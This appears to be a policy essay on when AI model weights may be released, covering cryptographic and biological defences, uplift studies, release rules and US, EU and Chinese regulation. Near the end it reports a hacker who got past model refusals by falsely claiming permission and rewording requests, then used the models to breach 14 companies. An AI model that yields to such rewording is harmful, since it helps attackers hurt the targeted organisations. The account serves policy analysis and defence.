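Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to respond. But she argues that people trust an algorithm because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so they would have less reason to trust it if fewer experts tried. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country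 or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The two AI companies cite her in their defence.

Her second point is strongest if rivals are close behind, because a pause would then leave American defenders knowing less while keeping the attack from others only briefly. If the American laboratories are well ahead, theft becomes the bigger worry, which favors a pause because an attack that nobody has worked out can't be stolen.

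Which research would stop also matters. Defenders already know that they must replace the old algorithms, so they would learn little from a faster attack on those, while a thief could gain a lot from it. Research on the new standards is more useful to defenders, because they are about to spend years installing them, and discovering a serious flaw in 2027 would be much less disruptive than discovering it in 2031. Otto reports that Anthropic's lattice result of 30 November left the company "somewhat less confident" in two of those standards over the long run.

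The cryptographer Matthew Green had made a related argument in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He thought AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, since the move to new algorithms was already under way. That would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, because there would then be nothing to switch to.

### What serves as a patch in biology

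Nobody can patch the human body against every dangerous pathogen, so society has to rely on partial defences that make a weapon harder to build or limit the harm after an attack.

| Defence | What it does | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Lets manufacturers refuse dangerous sequences and suspicious buyers | Months for a software update, many years for binding rules |
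| Disease surveillance | Reveals an outbreak sooner | 17 months to get 400 US wastewater sites reporting |
| Protective equipment | Blocks infection by many different pathogens | Up to a year for a large manufacturer to double its output |
| Vaccines | Protect people against a known pathogen | 326 days from the COVID-19 genome to authorisation |

#### Screening

Laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The US Department of Health and Human Services first published voluntary guidance for them in 2010. In 2024 the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement policy within 90 days, but that deadline passed without one.

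The screening software itself can improve much faster. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed proteins could evade it. They told the screening companies in confidence and worked with them on an update before publishing. The updated tools caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. This process closely resembled coordinated disclosure in software, and a head start of several months was enough. The update doesn't help when a company doesn't screen its orders.

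#### Surveillance and protective equipment

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national programme to test wastewater for COVID-19 in September 2020. About 400 sites were reporting by February 2022, when the agency put the results online. This was fast for a public health system, but the programme had emergency funding and was looking for a known virus, which is easier than detecting an unknown pathogen.

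Respirators work against many airborne diseases, so a government can buy them before it knows what the threat is. Waiting until an outbreak is much worse. In March 2020 the manufacturer 3M said it had doubled its output of N95 respirators to about 1.1 billion a year, and that doubling it again would take up to 12 months.

#### Vaccines

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Manufacturing and distribution took longer. A year after the first doses, more than half of the world's people had received one, but fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had, according to Our World in Data. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to cut the wait for a first authorisation to 100 days.

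That period starts when somebody identifies the pathogen. Software defenders can use a restricted model to find and fix a flaw before any attack, but vaccine developers can't make a vaccine for a pathogen they don't know about, however early they get access to a model. They can use the time to build factories and test adaptable vaccine designs, but few such projects finish in seven months.

### How much models help novices

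Early studies found that language models gave people little help with biological attacks. In 2024, researchers at RAND asked teams to plan an attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference between the plans. OpenAI tested 100 people the same year and found that a language model led to at most a mild improvement.

Later models did better. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people with ordinary internet access scored 25 percent on average for their plans, and people who also had the model scored 63 percent. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a serious risk. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) asked about practical laboratory problems that scientists usually learn to solve through experience. Expert virologists got 22 percent right in their own specialities, and OpenAI's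 o3 got 44 percent on the whole test.

Written tests leave out the manual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some of them randomly assigned to use AI models. The tasks were a harmless stand-in for the steps of a virology project. About four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all the core tasks, compared with about five with just the internet (6.6 percent), too few to tell whether AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a combined estimate put its advantage at 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

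By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology tasks done at a computer. Current models seem to be much better at giving people knowledge than practical laboratory skills. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier.

#### Open and closed models

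Open models seem to catch up at least as quickly in biological knowledge as in hacking. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that this open model, released in January 2026, had dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then at most about two months old. Kimi K2.5 also refused far fewer requests related to weapons than they did. SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed that refusing such requests has not become standard since then.

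If the window for biology opened with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it closed about eight months later with Kimi K2.5. That length is close to the estimates for hacking. In that time the screening companies could update their software, but the US government did not even replace its policy on which companies researchers may buy from.

### The objection that models supply neither materials nor skill

A person with perfect instructions still needs equipment, biological materials and the skill to use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig and colleagues, 2011), a study based partly on interviews with former members, stresses the group's difficulty in turning written knowledge into practice. The 2026 laboratory trial also suggests that instructions are not enough, since about 95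 percent of the novices with AI did not finish.

This is a good reason to doubt that an open model would soon let large numbers of amateurs build weapons. It is less reassuring about people who have laboratory training but lack expertise in one particular area. They fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" because they are skilled enough to use the help but still need it. The trials with novices don't measure how much these more skilled people would gain.

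Because a biological attacker needs materials, a DNA company can stop a project even if the attacker's model has no safeguards. Better screening of DNA orders would therefore make open models less dangerous, including those people have already downloaded. There is no similar way to stop hacking, since an attacker with an open model and a rented server already has nearly everything they need.

### When a longer delay is worth it

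The share of repairs finished in time is a poor measure when almost no repair can finish. Suppose broad biological defences take five years to build, and an open model adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a major attack until they are ready. If $p$ is this yearly risk, the total added risk is roughly

$$p \times \max(0,\; R - L)$$

A release after six months adds about 4.5 percentage points of risk, and a release after a year adds 4. The extra six months therefore remove half a percentage point of risk, although the earlier measure would show no benefit because no defence is finished in either case. For an attack that would kill a million people, that reduction means 5,000 fewer expected deaths. The numbers are invented, and a much smaller $p$ would make the benefit correspondingly small.

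The calculation assumes that somebody is building the defences. If nobody is, $R$ moves later with each month of delay, and the danger is the same when the delay ends.

A few months can be valuable when a particular repair can be finished in that time. Screening companies can update their software, and a web company can turn on post-quantum key agreement for its own servers. Before publishing a model, a developer could ask which repairs like these are unfinished.

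The case for withholding weights for years is strongest when the harm would be very large and irreversible, and when the defences are funded and have a completion date. Cryptography meets the last condition better than biology does, because governments and companies have set deadlines for the switch. A model that could rediscover the withheld attacks would do much less damage in 2031 than in 2027, except to traffic already recorded.

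For biology, the developer may also be able to remove hazardous material from the training text and publish a model that keeps its other abilities, which would preserve most of what researchers want from open weights. Withholding the whole model for years would deprive researchers of far more, and it would protect the public only as long as other developers held back as well.

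## Who decides when a model may be released

The developer usually decides. Z.ai set its own two-week delay, and Moonshot chose what to remove from its training data. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, which was already on sale. Officials, companies and researchers have since argued about what rule should govern such decisions.

### Four rules applied to one model

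Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that scores 60 percent on a test of building exploits. The company has used the model to find 1,000 serious flaws in popular software. For 400 of these, most users have installed a fix, and that number grows by 50 each month.

A *fixed capability threshold* would bar the release of any model that scored above a set level, say 50 percent. A *marginal-risk rule* would allow release if the model scored no more than, say, 10 points above the best open model. A *repair-linked delay* would make the company wait until most users had fixes for, say, 80 percent of the flaws. Under *approval after government testing*, officials would test the model for perhaps 30 days and then decide whether to allow its release.

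The table shows whether the company could publish, depending on how good the best existing open model is.

| Rule | Best open model scores 32% | Best open model scores 54% | Best open model scores 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | No | No | No |
| Marginal risk | No | Yes, now | Yes, now |
| Repair-linked delay | In eight months | In eight months | In eight months |
| Government testing | Up to the testers | Up to the testers | Up to the testers |

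The fixed threshold is the most predictable rule, because a company can find out early in development whether its model is likely to pass. But it becomes less useful as more capable models are released. Once attackers can download a model that scores 62 percent, blocking one that scores 60 mainly hurts the researchers and companies that wanted to use it. A threshold also gives developers a reason to test half-heartedly, since a model's score depends on how hard the testers try.

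The marginal-risk rule adapts to what attackers already have, but small increases in capability can add up. Starting from 32 percent, five releases, each scoring nine points higher than the last, would bring open models to 77 percent without breaking the rule. That is roughly the average score of the top US models on ExploitBench in July 2026.

A repair-linked delay is the only one of these rules that directly measures whether defenders are ready. It also gives the company a reason to pay for reviewers and maintainers, because faster repairs mean an earlier release. But the company could get the same result by looking for fewer flaws. The wait could also be very long: if open-source maintainers kept patching at their pace from May to November, they would need almost three years to fix 80 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. The rule therefore needs a maximum wait, like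 the deadline in coordinated disclosure, and an exception for cases where a rival has already published a better model.

Government testers still need a standard for judging the results. They would block the model in the middle column if they used a fixed threshold, but approve it if they compared it with other open models. Still, officials can use secret intelligence about attackers, and they have less reason than the developer to want the model to pass. CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

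Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants a standards body to run such tests. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. According to Clark in *Import AI 465*, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the process could become formal once the tests had proved reliable.

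### The coordination problem

A rule that binds one company does little if others can publish a comparable model. Suppose $n$ developers could each do so, and developer $i$ would wait for a time $T_i$ after defenders first get access. The patching window is then as long as the shortest wait:

$$L = \min(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

If four developers would wait 4, 7, 12 and 24 months before publishing a model, the window for patching lasts four months. It still lasts four months if the three more patient developers double their waits. If the least patient developer agrees to wait a year, the window grows to seven months, because the developer with the seven-month wait then publishes first.

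Marginal-risk reasoning makes this worse. If two companies finish equally capable models in the same week, each can argue that the other will publish anyway, so its own release adds almost no risk. If both act on that argument, defenders lose the time to patch that they would have had if both companies had waited. Each company also gains customers by publishing, while most of the harm from attacks falls on other people.

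Each company could promise to hold back its model's weights for an agreed time as long as the others do the same. This would be easy to check, because everyone can see when a company publishes weights. But a single broken promise would end the arrangement permanently, because nobody can recall a published model. The agreement would have to include every developer near the frontier, in China as well as the United States, and a newcomer could attract customers by staying out.

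#### What developers have promised

Most commitments so far come from developers of closed models. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic promised to give US government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to help the testers, and to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. It wants these practices to become binding rules for all frontier developers.

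Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. An open model could never meet a condition that depends on the quality of its safeguards. The pause can give defenders more time if Anthropic lets them use the new models in the meantime, as it did with Mythos Preview, and if no rival sells or publishes a similar model.

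Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate covers the training delay, not the pause on releases, but it shows that one company may achieve little when others keep going.

OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models under pressure from the Trump administration. On 26 June it confirmed that only a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government would get them at first. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as the best route to a wider release but did not want it to become the long-term default.

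Among developers of open models, Moonshot has come closest to a similar commitment. It has said that it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, but this doesn't commit it to a waiting time, and that frontier keeps advancing.

### The rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a fixed threshold above which a developer takes on extra duties but may still publish the model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The largest version of Meta's open Llama 3.1 (2024) used almost four times that amount. The European Commission can also put a similarly capable model in this category if its training used less computing.

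Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model that poses systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open models are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, so they then have much the same duties as developers of closed models.

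The Act does not require the Commission to approve a release, but the Commission can later order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines. An order could switch off a closed model, as happened with Fable, but could at most remove the official download of an open one.

The amount of computing used to train a model is also a crude measure of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench without a new base model. The Act's duty to assess risks matters more here than its computing threshold, but even with an assessment before publication, the developer still makes the first decision about release.

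The Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so being based in China doesn't exempt Z.ai or Moonshot. An order would be harder to enforce against a company with few European staff or assets.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, mostly concern services for the Chinese public. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, and they set no limit on hacking ability. They leave it largely unclear whether a company may publish weights for the rest of the world. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's filtering went beyond what the measures require.

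### The United States: voluntary tests and one compulsory order

In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, saw no need yet to restrict open models. It told officials to keep monitoring the dangers and prepare to act if the risks grew (Fortune, 2024). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly, promoting American ones as a source of influence abroad, and left release decisions largely to developers.

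After Mythos Preview, the government wanted to see the most capable models earlier. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs the head of the NSA to decide, using secret tests, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of these models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licences for model releases.

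#### What the government ordered Anthropic to do

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic through an "is informed" letter. As Lawfare explained, such a letter lets the department restrict a company's exports immediately, without the usual public consultation.

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the company obtained a licence. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic switched both models off, so Americans lost access too, although the letter did not bar them from using the models.

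The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

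Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. That exemption seems to fit published weights better than a model behind an interface. If so, export controls, the government's fastest tool, work best on closed models, which their developers can already withdraw, and barely work on open ones.

The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.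 Spencer Fane notes that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing it and no way to appeal.

Anthropic argued that the bypass added little marginal risk. The weaker models that had reproduced the Amazon researchers' findings included Kimi K2.7, an open model from China, so attackers lost little when Fable was switched off. The government seems to have applied a stricter standard, under which a break in the safeguards was enough reason to act. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop new frontier releases, since nobody can make safeguards perfect. It still supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and open process.

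#### Why open models are outside the testing framework

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies the voluntary testing framework it had designed under the June order. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models. If an American company built the hypothetical model above, officials might want to test it before release if the weights were to stay private, but the model would be exempt if the company planned to publish them, even though nobody could enforce safeguards on it afterwards.

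Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, says open models that are exempt at first may face review if their abilities jump. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

The administration's reasons seem to be partly economic. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, complained in July that the leading closed laboratories were already a duopoly by revenue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition. A voluntary framework also has little influence over Chinese developers, because it depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington.

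Officials considered tougher measures against Chinese open models, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration focused instead on making American models more competitive.

The framework was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Companies may treat a voluntary test as compulsory if they remember what happened to Fable. But a new developer that can't read the framework has little idea what it has to do.

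On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Vance took a similar view in 2024, warning that technology executives wanted rules that would protect their companies from competition.

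Two bills in Congress would give the federal government binding powers over AI models. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Aspen Digital, it would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow down or shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so if a model could cause catastrophic harm. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out publishing the weights of any model the bill covers. The other bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent, catastrophic risk.

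### Limits on release or investment in defence

On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly urged company boards and executives to prepare for AI-assisted attacks within months. The agencies wrote that attackers were already using AI to work faster.

When the agencies made this appeal, the US order still barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos 5. The agencies were therefore urging security teams in the other four countries to hurry while those teams had no access to two of the best models for the job. The two policies conflict unless the US government can exempt allied defenders quickly. The first exemptions came four days after the appeal.

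Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the call to prepare as a sign that governments could no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to trustworthy users. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the call itself, since a government can strengthen its defences and still try to delay attackers.

#### The case for limits

Most AI policy assumes that a few companies control the strongest models, so governments can ask them to check their customers and block dangerous requests. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that open models as good as Kimi K3 completely change this, because users can run them without going through a company.

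A government also can't reverse its decision to allow a dangerous release when the damage appears, whereas delaying a harmless model for six months sets researchers and customers back six months. This difference supports a short delay while testers examine a model, even when they think it is probably safe. It supports a permanent ban less strongly, because researchers and customers would lose more the longer the ban lasted.

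Domestic limits on release have much less effect on models published abroad. If an American company would have published in March and a Chinese one publishes in April, an American rule gives defenders only one extra month to patch. A longer delay would need an agreement with China, or measures that slow its developers, such as chip controls. Both are harder to arrange than a domestic rule.

Governments could also restrict the use of foreign models at home. Banning American cloud companies from hosting them would inconvenience petty criminals who can't run a large model themselves, but also American defenders who depend on the same services. A foreign attacker could rent machines elsewhere. Brookings, a research institute, opposes a ban on Chinese open models because it would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It cites the high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which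 it blames for higher prices and less choice. The comparison is fair on the economic costs, but it leaves out the risk that someone could use an open model to break into a hospital's network.

#### The case for defence

Better defences help against an attack whichever model the attacker uses, open or closed, and wherever the model's developer is based. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS obtained his working files and found that he often gave the models only vague, unskilled instructions. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past these refusals by rewording the requests.

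Anthropic has since introduced much stricter filters on Fable, so closed developers can do more now than this case suggests. But a rule against open weights would not have protected those 14 companies, which needed fewer exposed services and faster detection.

Aspen Digital argues that Washington has put too much effort into restricting models and too little into helping the organisations that attackers target. It wants the government to provide a catalogue of useful models, open and closed, along with training and people to check the results. The June executive order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

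The same order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The administration launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Aspen Digital welcomed the launch but found no public explanation of how the programme would check patches or help organisations that can't install them. Without that help, the programme could add to maintainers' existing backlog of reports.

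A new defence programme takes months to hire people and repair systems. Suppose a government funds a project to secure 100 hospitals in nine months, at a steady pace. If a comparable open model appears after four months, about 44 hospitals will be ready. Delaying the model by three months would raise that to about 78, while tripling the project's speed would secure all 100 in three months. A government that can't influence a foreign developer can still speed up its own project, if it can find enough engineers.
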